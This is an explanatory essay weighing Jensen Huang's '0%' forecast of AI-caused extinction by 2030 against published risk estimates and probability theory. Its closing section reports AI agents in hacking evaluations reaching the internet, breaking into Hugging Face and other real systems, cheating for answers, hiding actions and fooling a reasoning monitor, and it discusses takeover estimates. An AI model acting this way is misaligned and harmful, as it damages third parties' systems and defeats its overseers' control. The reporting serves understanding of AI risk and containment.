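The blogger Scott Alexander is worried about AI, but the dates he gives in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* fall after 2030. In the scenario he considers most likely, AI able to do 90% of knowledge work arrives in 2031. The "point of no return", by which he means the point after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them, comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

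He is unsure of these dates, so his estimates still imply some risk by 2030. He gives a 25% chance that such AI arrives by 2027 and a 25% chance that the point of no return follows within three years. If the two are independent, the chance of reaching that point by about 2030 is at least 6%. He also gives a 20% chance that the first AIs to cross it will want to eliminate humanity. Multiplying the 6% by this 20% gives a little over 1%, though the deaths might come after 2030.

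Someone who expects dangerous systems in 2027 would instead put the risk by 2030 higher, since most of the years before Huang's deadline would then be dangerous. The later years might also be safer, because people who survived the first such systems would probably have learned to control them. The last row of the table shows the extreme case.

Some forecasters have moved their timelines earlier. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company could reach that stage without having a system able to kill anyone, but an earlier date leaves more time before the end of 2030 for the other steps needed for AI to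 end the world.

According to the Metaculus forecasts in *Probability of AI-caused disaster*, the danger peaks before 2031, but more than half of it comes after that.

### Checking the method against stated figures

Some forecasters have estimated the risk for both 2030 and 2100, so their figures can be used to test the conversions. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute published estimates for both years from the 2022 tournament, which counted a world population below 5,000 as extinction. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute also asked its current expert panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the answers separately for slow progress, in which AI remains a capable assistant, and for rapid progress, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030.

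The next table shows the calculated values beside the stated ones. Each calculation covers the period from the date of the estimate to the end of 2030.

| Whose estimate | Event | Long-range figure (stated) | 2030, constant rate (calculated) | 2030, rising rate (calculated) | 2030 (stated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | More than 10% in ten years | More than 4.4% | More than 1.9% | None |
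| Median AI researcher, 2023 | Extinction or severe disempowerment | 5% in 100 years | 0.37% | 0.03% | None |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 0.38% by 2100 | 0.04% | 0.004% | 0.0001% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | Extinction by AI | 3% by 2100 | 0.3% | 0.03% | 0.02% |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2.13% by 2100 | 0.23% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| Median AI specialist, 2022 | AI kills more than 10% of people | 12% by 2100 | 1.3% | 0.14% | 0.35% |
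| Median panel expert, 2026, if progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people | 2% by 2100 | 0.12% | 0.008% | 0.08% |
| Median panel expert, 2026, if progress is rapid | AI kills more than 10% of people | 10% by 2100 | 0.65% | 0.04% | 1% |

The survey row uses the median from Grace and colleagues because the formulas keep respondents in the same order, so the middle respondent over a century is still the middle respondent for 2030. The formulas shrink small and large answers by different proportions, so converting the mean would not give the average of the converted answers. The 100-year deadline made no difference to the median, so the calculated 0.37% may be more precise than anything the respondents had in mind.

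The constant rate gives an extinction risk by 2030 that is 400 times the superforecasters' own estimate, and the rising rate gives one about 40 times their estimate. They thought AI was about 300 times as likely to cause extinction by 2050 as by 2030, so they placed almost none of the risk before 2030. Their estimates depended partly on when powerful AI would arrive. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate for 2100 when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070.

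The AI specialists' figure of 0.02% is close to the rising-rate value, but it comes from only 29 people. Among the five who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts, the median for 2030 was 0.0003%. Five people are too few to settle what well-informed people thought in 2022, but their median makes 0.02% an unreliable guide to it.

The 2026 figures reverse the pattern. If progress is rapid, the experts' stated 1% by 2030 is higher than either conversion, so they expect a higher annual risk before 2031 than the average over the rest of the century. The institute summarizes rapid progress as raising the risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from 0.08% to 1%. Someone who now expects rapid progress therefore has little reason to use the rising rate merely because it fitted some of the 2022 forecasts.

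This is the best recent evidence about 2030, although it concerns a disaster that could leave 90% of people alive. In the 2022 tournament, AI specialists' median estimate for extinction by 2030 was about 1/17 of their estimate for that smaller disaster, and superforecasters' was about 1/100. If the same ratios held now, the panel's 1% would correspond to an extinction risk between 0.01% and 0.06%. This is a rough calculation from two different groups, but both figures round to 0% at the nearest whole percent.

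Many well-known estimates cannot go into the table because the formulas require a timeframe, T. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from 10% to 99.9% and warns that many of the experts gave no timeframe. Manifold's prices of 7% and 12% need no conversion because traders were betting on 2030.

### Changing the event

The event an estimate covers can matter as much as its date. Shendruk lists Amodei's 10–25% as a probability of extinction, but Amodei told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". That could include outcomes in which most people live.

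The highest figures for 2030 are for permanent loss of control. Christiano's 15% covers the three years to September 2029. Extending it to the end of 2030 gives 21% if the hazard rate is constant and 28% if it rises steadily. His separate estimate for the first year is 4%, which is between the 5.3% implied by a constant rate and the 1.8% implied by a rising one. A curve fitted to both of his estimates gives about 23% by the end of 2030. That figure assumes the danger keeps growing along the same curve for the 15 months after September 2029, so a slowdown or better security would lower it.

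In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt estimates what would happen if misaligned AIs seized power. He expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, on average, and puts the chance of human extinction at about 25%. He thinks the main danger is that AIs would expand industry until the Earth was uninhabitable. But keeping people alive would take less than a billionth of the resources the AIs could eventually use, so even a slight preference for human survival might be enough. One reader replied that he put the chance of AIs caring even that much at no more than 10–15%, which would make extinction far more likely.

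Multiplying the 23% for loss of control by Greenblatt's 25% gives an extinction risk of about 6%, but this includes any extinction within 300 years of the takeover. An industrial expansion large enough to boil the oceans would take time. Greenblatt gives a 5% chance that the takeover itself kills everyone if the expansion does not, and using that 5% instead gives a risk of about 1%. Both the takeover and the deaths would have to happen before the end of 2030 for Huang to be wrong, so the risk by then should be lower still. Christiano may not share Greenblatt's view of what follows a takeover, but someone who accepts both sets of numbers could put loss of control by 2030 above 20% and extinction by then below 1%.

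Smaller disasters are also much more likely than extinction. The institute's 2026 panel estimated the risk of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave it a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happened, a one-in-four chance of coming by 2031. Together these imply about a 16% chance by 2031. The superforecasters, the group least worried about extinction, gave it 70% by 2050, which implies a slightly higher chance by 2031, about 18%.

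PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* describes a study that uses "catastrophic" even more loosely. Two MIT research groups asked 272 researchers, policymakers and technologists about 24 categories of AI risk, and the estimated chance of catastrophic outcomes was at least 10% for 18 of them. The study concerned damage to society and the natural world, so a participant could give an estimate that high and still agree with Huang that the world will not end.

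### Agreement about 2030, disagreement about later

An estimate below 0.5% for the end of 2030 rounds to Huang's 0%. The median estimates of superforecasters and AI specialists in 2022 are below that threshold, as is the median estimate of AI researchers in 2023 under either conversion. Hubinger's could come close. If he expects no danger before 2029 and a hazard rate that rises steadily afterwards, a ten-year risk of 10% implies a risk of 0.2% by the start of 2030 and 0.7% by its end. The hazard rate would reach 2.7% a year by September 2036. He and Huang would then disagree almost entirely about the years after 2030, but still substantially, because Huang also rejected the ten-year warning.

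Others disagree with Huang about 2030 itself. Kokotajlo said on *The Daily Show* that there was "a 70% chance of all humans dead or something similarly bad", and guessed "something like five years" when asked about timing, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Could Make Humans Obsolete, Pose Extinction Risk, Say Ex-OpenAI Researcher*. He may have meant that dangerous AI would arrive within five years and the deaths would come later. If he meant the deaths, his estimate for 2030 would be far from zero under any hazard rate.

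Survival to 2031 would do very little to settle a disagreement that is mainly about later decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes 22 people who disagreed in this way. The worried participants put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. At a constant rate over 75 years, 20% is about 0.3% a year, so both sides would expect to get through this decade. They worked together to find other questions, with answers due by 2030, that would do the most to change their minds.

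## Whether a probability can be exactly zero

Most journalists repeated Huang's 0% without asking whether he meant exactly zero. Zero differs from one in a million in what could change the speaker's mind and in which published estimates it contradicts, even though the two look similar in a headline.

### How commentators treated the figure

Dina was an exception, and wrote in The Next Web that "zero is a strong number" and that the AI laboratories themselves do not use it. They publish safety frameworks, risk estimates and capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that trigger extra precautions. Dina sees these as tools for working under uncertainty, whereas saying 0% expresses confidence. The contrast is fair, but a threshold is a plan rather than a forecast, so a company could adopt one for biological weapons and still be sure that the world will survive past 2030.

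Other outlets repeated the figure. The Indian news agency IANS reported a "zero per cent" chance in *AI poses 'zero' pc risk of world's end by 2030* (2026). The celebrity news site TMZ took the figure literally, as "absolutely no chance", in *Nvidia CEO Claims There's A '0% Chance' World Will End From A.I* (2026), then joked that this held at least for the next four years. Hong (2026) quoted the sentence again in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*, two weeks after the broadcast.

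Huang's critics mostly had other complaints. Lance Ulanoff, in TechRadar's *8 wild quotes from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's latest interview*, called him disconnected from other people's lives. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus came closer to this question two days before CBS released its excerpt. After the BBC played him clips of Altman, Huang and the American senator Bernie Sanders, he described all three in *Sam Altman says trust me* (2026) as talking nonsense of one kind or another "with perfect conviction". Sanders thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons, so Marcus was objecting to certainty on both sides.

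Nobody prominent seems to have defended an exact zero. The closest thing to a defence came in April, five months before the interview, when Mowshowitz wrote that Huang uses "aggressive framing" and makes self-serving arguments, but does not make absurd predictions. A reader who trusts that judgement would take "0%" as framing.

### Bayes' rule and Cromwell's rule

The main objection to a literal zero comes from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is simplest with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false:

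new odds = old odds × (how many times likelier the evidence is if the danger is real)

Suppose someone puts the chance that AI kills everyone by the end of 2030 at one in a million. They then learn something that is 1,000 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, such as that an AI system has copied itself onto thousands of computers and defeated every attempt to remove it. Their probability rises to about 0.1%. A second, independent piece of evidence just as strong raises it to about 50%.

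Someone who assigns an event a probability of exactly zero can never raise it under Bayes' rule, because new evidence multiplies the starting probability, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. They would have to treat every alarming discovery as a coincidence, however much evidence accumulated.

The British statistician Dennis Lindley argued for keeping probabilities of 0 and 1 for statements that logic alone settles, such as 2 + 2 = 5. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's 1650 letter begging the leaders of the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken". Lindley advised leaving a little probability even for the moon being made of green cheese, because someone who gave it none would not change their mind when astronauts came home with samples.

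Yudkowsky went further in a 2008 essay, "0 and 1 Are Not Probabilities". He measured belief by the logarithm of the odds, so evidence that changes the odds tenfold moves a person one step. Going from one in a thousand to one in a million takes three steps, and reaching zero takes infinitely many. So a person who begins with some doubt cannot reach zero with any finite amount of evidence, unless they observe something that could not happen if the danger were real. For extinction by the end of 2030, the obvious example is people still being alive in 2031.

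The same reasoning forbids a forecast of certain doom. Yudkowsky's own "more than 95%" obeys it.

His title is overstated, because standard probability theory includes 0 and 1, and mathematicians would find it awkward to do without them. Lindley's version is easier to defend because it is advice about which beliefs to hold, not a claim about mathematics.

Philosophers have argued over a related principle called regularity, which requires everything possible to have a probability above zero. Critics have a good counterexample in a fair coin tossed forever. The chance that every toss lands heads is smaller than any positive number, so in the ordinary number system it must be zero, even though every sequence of tosses is possible.

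Defenders of regularity replied that the chance could be an infinitesimal, a quantity above zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. In 2007 the philosopher Timothy Williamson published an argument against this reply. If the chance of heads on every toss is x, the chance of heads on every toss from the second onwards should also be x, since that too is an endless run of heads. But getting heads every time also requires heads on the first toss, which halves the chance. So x equals half of x, which is true only if x is zero. Alan Hájek, another critic, has argued more generally that some sets of possibilities are too large for every possibility to have a positive probability in any number system.

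The critics' argument does little to support Huang's 0%, even if they are right that a probability of zero can be reasonable and does not mean "impossible". Their examples need infinitely many outcomes, each specified in endless detail. "AI kills everyone by the end of 2030" is a broad outcome that could happen in many ways, more like getting at least one head in the next ten coin tosses than getting one particular infinite sequence.

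### The chance that the argument is wrong

Someone might accept all this and still say that the danger is impossible, because they have a sound argument that it cannot happen. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show why even a very good argument does not justify zero. An expert who calculates the risk of a disaster is really giving the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound. The full probability also has to include the chance that it is not. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound:

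P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of a disaster at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed and, if it is, a one in a thousand chance of the disaster. Multiplying these gives one in a million, so the reader's estimate should be about a thousand times the report's. If the report had called the disaster impossible, the reader's estimate should still be one in a million, because the report could still be flawed.

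A one-in-a-thousand chance that the report is wrong is probably too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract 0.1% to 1% of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get the dose wrong in about 1–2% of the drug administrations that researchers have checked, even though a patient's life may depend on the arithmetic.

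Even when the arithmetic is right, a calculation can be wrong because of an error in the underlying theory or model. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated from the flow of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. His estimate was far too low because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of Castle Bravo, the American thermonuclear bomb test at Bikini Atoll in 1954, understood the physics but left one reaction, involving lithium-7, out of their model. Nielsen (2026), in *Which Future?*, gives the expected blast as 6 megatons and the actual one as 15. The fallout exposed more than a thousand people to serious radiation.

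Ord and colleagues took their main example from particle colliders, which smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole planet into the same kind of matter. Physicists answered that cosmic rays have been causing such collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis put the risk below two in a billion for each year of operation.

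That analysis needed about 30 steps. With one chance in 10,000 of a mistake at each step, the chance of at least one mistake is about 0.3%, more than a million times the risk that the analysis reported. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the analysis. The Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Correcting for this, they lowered the upper limit on the risk to less than one in a trillion a year. The flaw was harmless, but the experts had relied on the argument without noticing it.

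Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano did better when they assessed whether the larger collider at CERN, near Geneva, might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth. They gave three arguments, each of which would apply if the one before it failed. Several theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar black holes that got stuck inside the Earth and other bodies without destroying them. If it survived and lost its charge, either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

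Even with all this, their paper gave no probability, concluding that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal analysis of such experiments, reports that Mangano did give a figure in a talk at Oxford, less than 10⁻⁴⁰. It objects that the chance of a mistake in the reasoning is far larger than that. It quotes the physicist Lisa Randall, who said in another context that a prediction of low risk "is meaningless" if the uncertainty in its assumptions is much greater.

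Huang's case is much weaker than the safety case for the colliders. He gave reasons in interviews, with no calculation and no second argument. Suppose the risk by the end of 2030 is zero if his reasoning is sound and 1% if it is flawed, and there is a 1% chance that it is flawed. The overall risk is then 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. That rounds to 0%, but it is a hundred times the superforecasters' median, and with eight billion people alive it is equivalent to 800,000 expected deaths.

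A 1% chance of a flaw is too low for Huang's argument, since Klein found gaps in it during a single conversation. The hardest number to choose is the risk if Huang is wrong, though published estimates help somewhat. If that risk is 0.02%, the AI specialists' 2022 figure, the overall risk rounds to 0% even if Huang's reasoning is worthless. If it is 4.4%, the constant-rate version of Hubinger's estimate, the overall risk reaches 0.5% once the chance of a flaw is about 11%. Someone choosing between Huang's view and Hubinger's would therefore have to be about 89% sure that Huang is right to round the risk down to 0%.

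Ord and colleagues answer the objection that uncertainty about an argument could lower an estimate as easily as raise it. It could for middling estimates, but a probability can't be below zero, so any correction to an estimate of zero must be upwards.

Another objection is that the method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not end the world. They reply that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, and that not dropping it seems just as likely to cause disaster, so the two risks cancel out. AI is a harder case, because many researchers have described how it might kill people, but the reply still partly applies. A world without advanced AI has dangers too, and someone who thinks AI would help prevent a pandemic or a nuclear war has to weigh that against the risk from AI.

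They admit that their argument also applies to itself. Even if there is a 90% chance that they are wrong and the report's estimate of one in a billion should stand, averaging the two views gives about one in ten million, which is a hundred times higher.

Very small probabilities can still be reasonable. They note Yudkowsky's remark that running a lottery requires getting probabilities below one in a million right. But a lottery's organisers know exactly how the draw works and can watch it thousands of times, and nobody understands AI that well.

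### Rounding and practical certainty

The best defence of Huang's figure is that people rarely use "0%" to mean exactly zero. Someone who says there is a 0% chance of rain in the desert tomorrow means that rain is very unlikely, not that it is physically impossible. When probabilities are rounded to the nearest whole per cent, 0% covers anything below 0.5%.

Rounding is honest as long as nobody needs the lost detail, but here somebody might. In the earlier example, a slowdown that halved the risk was worthwhile if the risk was above 0.025%. A risk of 0.4% rounds to 0%, yet it is 16 times that threshold, and halving it would save 16 million lives on average. Small risks also add up over time. A risk of 0.4% a year rounds to 0% each year but comes to about 9.5% over 25 years.

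A second, older defence comes from the French economist and mathematician Antoine Augustin Cournot, who argued in 1843 that an event with a vanishingly small probability, such as a heavy cone balancing on its tip, is physically impossible. Without some such principle, it is hard to connect probabilities with the world, because even a probability of one in a trillion would not strictly rule an event out. The twentieth-century French mathematician Émile Borel stated the principle as a law that sufficiently improbable events never happen. For one person's everyday decisions, he set the limit at about one in a million.

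The superforecasters' median for 2030 is one in a million, which equals Borel's limit. But Borel used a far lower limit, 10⁻¹⁵, for events on the scale of the whole Earth. Human extinction is on that scale, and the superforecasters' median is a billion times higher than the lower limit.

Some recent philosophers have revived the idea to avoid a puzzle called Pascal's mugging, which Bostrom made famous. A stranger promises an astronomical reward in exchange for a wallet. If the reward is large enough, even a minuscule chance that the stranger is telling the truth seems to make it rational to hand over the wallet. These philosophers ignore all probabilities below a threshold, though they disagree about where to put it. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon ignored anything below one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day. In 2019 Bradley Monton proposed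 about one in two quadrillion. That is 200 billion times smaller, so a person could choose one threshold or the other to defend or dismiss nearly any estimate of extinction by 2030.

Another weakness of thresholds is that the result depends on the period chosen. A risk of one in 1,000, spread evenly over the days between the CBS interview and the end of 2030, is less than one in a million a day. Someone who applied Borel's everyday limit each day would ignore the risk every time, even though it is well above the limit for the whole period.

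*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay on how the public should judge warnings of disaster, considers whether Pascal's mugging is a sound objection to warnings about AI. It compares these warnings with those that engineers gave before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986. The bigger the possible disaster, the lower the probability at which people should take a warning seriously. The essay answers the objection by saying that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny". That is true of Hubinger's 10% over a decade and Christiano's 15% for loss of control, but not of every estimate of extinction by 2030, so the objection still partly applies to Huang's narrower question.

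Someone who treats a one-in-a-million risk as practically impossible doesn't violate Cromwell's rule, because they still assign it a probability above zero and only leave it out of their decisions. If an alarming discovery raises that probability above their threshold, they will consider the risk again. Someone who assigns exactly zero can't learn from evidence in this way.

### Which reading fits Huang's words

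Huang had just said that 2030 was "not going to be the end of the world", and the 0% repeated this as a number. People speak this way for emphasis, and the "extremely unlikely" he gave Joe Rogan also suggests that he did not mean exactly zero. He based that answer partly on a belief that extra computing power is going into making AI more accurate, according to *AI Isn’t Racing Toward Doom, Nvidia’s CEO Tells Rogan* (Ticong, 2025). TechSpot reported that Huang declined to answer directly when Rogan raised Musk's 20%.

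Rogan's question about control had no deadline. An AI takeover that kills everyone by the end of 2030 is only one way people could lose control, so it must be less likely than losing control at all. Someone who thinks losing control is extremely unlikely can put the chance of such a takeover at 0% without having changed his mind, as long as he is rounding.

Huang's phrase "complete nonsense" in July, however, rules out even a small chance, and his advice to governments comes close to doing so. Hong reports that at a G20 event in early September, Huang argued that governments should regulate "actual and pragmatic harm" and not "hypothetical, theoretical harm". In practice, that gives extinction no weight, which is reasonable only if the chance is small enough to ignore. Huang has never argued that the chance is, say, one in a million rather than one in 300.

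A literal zero doesn't fit well with Huang's call to shut down laboratories that lose control, or with his company's safety work. When Nvidia launched its safety software, he said that AI would reach its potential only "if we solve AI safety". If his probability could never change, he would have no reason to watch for trouble. He most likely means that he is sure AI won't end the world by 2030 and sees no point in giving a more exact number.

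The next table compares three readings with the published estimates for extinction by 2030.

| What "0%" means | Highest risk it allows | Estimates it fits | Estimates it contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly zero | None | The seven tournament participants who answered zero | Every estimate above zero, including the median superforecaster's 0.0001% |
| Practically impossible, by Borel's everyday limit | 0.0001% | The median superforecaster's, just | The median AI specialist's 0.02%; the 2023 survey median, which converts to 0.03–0.37% |
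| Rounded to the nearest whole percent | Just under 0.5% | The median superforecaster's, the median AI specialist's and the converted survey median | Manifold's 7% and 12%; Hubinger's, unless nearly all of his 10% falls after 2030 |

Huang disagrees with nearly everyone, including forecasters who are not worried at all, only if he means exactly zero. Critics who take him literally are therefore attacking the version of his claim that is easiest to refute, and probably not the one he believes. But his listeners can't tell from "0%" whether he would accept one in a million or one in 300, and governments might reasonably respond differently to those two risks.

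### What survival would prove

Human survival to 1 January 2030 would be weak evidence that Huang was right, weaker even than survival for a full decade. If the yearly risk is constant, Hubinger's estimate implies a 3.4% chance of extinction by then, so survival is about 1.035 times as likely on Huang's view as on Hubinger's. Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would then give Huang's a 50.9% chance of being right. It would take about 87 independent tests like this one, all ending in survival, to favour Huang by 20 to 1.

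The world's survival to 2030 would be only 1.000001 times as likely if the risk from AI were exactly zero as it would be if the risk were one in a million, the superforecasters' estimate. No realistic number of tests could distinguish between those two probabilities.

Surviving until 2030 would not show that the risk had been zero, and Tegmark and Bostrom's point about colliders might make survival even weaker evidence. Anyone looking back from 2030 will find that humanity survived, however dangerous the preceding years were. Philosophers disagree about how much to correct for this, but the correction could only reduce a factor that is already close to one.

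The two best-known rules for scoring forecasts treat a probability of zero very differently. The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave the actual outcome. Lower scores are better under both rules.

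| Forecast of extinction | Brier score if people survive | Brier score if they do not | Logarithmic score if people survive | Logarithmic score if they do not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0 | Infinite |
| 0.0001% | 0.000000000001 | 0.999998 | 0.000001 | 13.8 |
| 3.4% | 0.0012 | 0.933 | 0.035 | 3.4 |

If people survive, Huang gets a perfect score under both rules, and Hubinger's converted estimate scores almost as well. If they do not, the Brier score penalises a forecast of zero only slightly more than one of 3.4%. The logarithmic score gives a forecast of zero an infinite penalty, so Huang's average penalty would stay infinite however many other questions he forecast correctly.

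Both rules reward forecasters for saying what they believe, but they penalize rounding very differently. If Huang's true belief were 0.4% and he said 0%, he would expect to lose a negligible 0.000016 points under the Brier rule. Under the logarithmic rule, his expected loss would be infinite, even if his true belief were one in a trillion. The Brier rule therefore suits people who think a small enough chance may as well be zero, while the logarithmic rule suits those who agree with Lindley.

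## Whether developers can contain AI systems and hold them back

Huang's engineering argument assumes that developers can contain their AI systems during testing and are willing to hold back any system they cannot control. There is now some evidence on both assumptions. Several laboratories reported containment failures in 2026, and OpenAI twice halted training of its newest models.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

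OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. Each agent had to attack a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately and without internet access. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to exchange messages, reach the internet and enter other companies' systems, mostly to look for answers to the test. OpenAI never intended to release the model chiefly responsible.

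OpenAI attributes the behaviour partly to training. It had rewarded models that reached answers in unintended ways, and this kind of cheating became more common during one of the training runs behind the model. The test made the problem worse because it included 198 tasks, out of 898, that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents rarely gave up. Most had already obtained the right answer by cheating, but carried on because they expected a grader to check how they had found it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

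The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. They sometimes tried to hide what they were doing, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026). The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data or products. The company called it a "warning shot" and wrote that it should never have happened.

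OpenAI had several chances to stop it. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided the evaluation could continue. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, three days before OpenAI received the alert that led it to the agents. By then, 54 days had passed since an agent first reached the internet.

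OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but was not running it on these tests. The company later ran it on the records and concluded that the software would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

Most of this information comes from OpenAI itself. According to Fortune (2026), the company asked two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate only the week of 7 to 13 July. That week includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June.

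### Anthropic's four incidents

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but the models did not have to escape from anything, because a configuration error in tests built by an outside company had left the connection open.

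In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 systems installed, then used a password or key from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By September it had concluded instead that the models were reckless and had disregarded good evidence that they were not in a simulation. Its researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

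Anthropic judged the incidents serious but narrow. Each run involved a single copy of a model working on its assigned task, and the company found no coordination, concealment or wider goals. But its tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, which is an improvement but still too high to accept outside a simulation.

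### Faulty isolation or a wider failure

Much of the evidence supports Huang's view that these are faults engineers can find and fix. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. OpenAI has since tightened its sandboxes and now requires its stronger models' reasoning to be monitored during tests like these. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

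His critics see a wider failure. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers who led the writing of three state AI safety laws also called the incidents a warning shot. They argued that if researchers cannot reliably stop models from going rogue, the systems that keep society running are at risk. They thought a coordinated slowdown was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

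The critics' best argument is that a sandbox is software, and these models are getting better at finding flaws in software. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through flaws that nobody had known about. Fixing those flaws may not be enough to contain the next model. Nvidia's engineers have never faced this problem, because a chip does not search for weaknesses in the equipment that is testing it.

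Isolation also cannot solve the whole problem, because agents need access to the outside world to be useful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a better sandbox would have made no difference.

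Huang's condition for an ordinary engineering problem is that its cause is known. The open connection in Anthropic's tests clearly meets that condition. The models' behaviour does not yet meet it, because Anthropic looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in its training and found no definitive root cause.

### What Nvidia has offered

On 28 September, five days after the Klein interview appeared, Nvidia released its Open Agent Safety Platform. One part, OpenShell, denies an agent all access by default, then grants only the permissions its task requires. Nvidia says OpenShell enforces these rules outside the agent, where nothing the model writes can change them. The other part, Sentry, runs on a separate chip and can cut off a suspicious agent within milliseconds. The tools also look for workarounds, such as a blocked agent creating several others to carry on, according to Nellis (2026),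 in *Nvidia releases AI safety software*.

Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, said that "from what we know, this new security platform could have stopped the breach" if laboratories had been using it early on to evaluate their models. Nellis and The Straits Times' *Nvidia debuts system designed to stop AI agents from going awry* (2026) both strengthened his "could have" to "would have" in their opening sentences.

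His claim is plausible, but OpenAI says much the same about the monitoring software it already owned and had not switched on. New tools help only if laboratories use them on every risky experiment, including those staff consider routine. Anthropic is among the platform's dozens of launch partners, but Boitano would not say whether Anthropic or OpenAI planned to use it to monitor training runs.

Anthropic's tests of its own monitors also bear on Huang's idea that AI should watch AI. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's reasoning that the systems were simulated and nobody was being harmed. So a monitor that relies on a model's own account can repeat the model's mistake.

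### Whether competition prevents restraint

The second premise is about what companies choose to do. Klein challenged it with the employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories wrote that each company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace it. Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

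Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, according to Fortune (2026). By the evening of publication, about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that Mowshowitz quotes. Employees may have had many reasons for not signing, so these shares don't measure how many agree.

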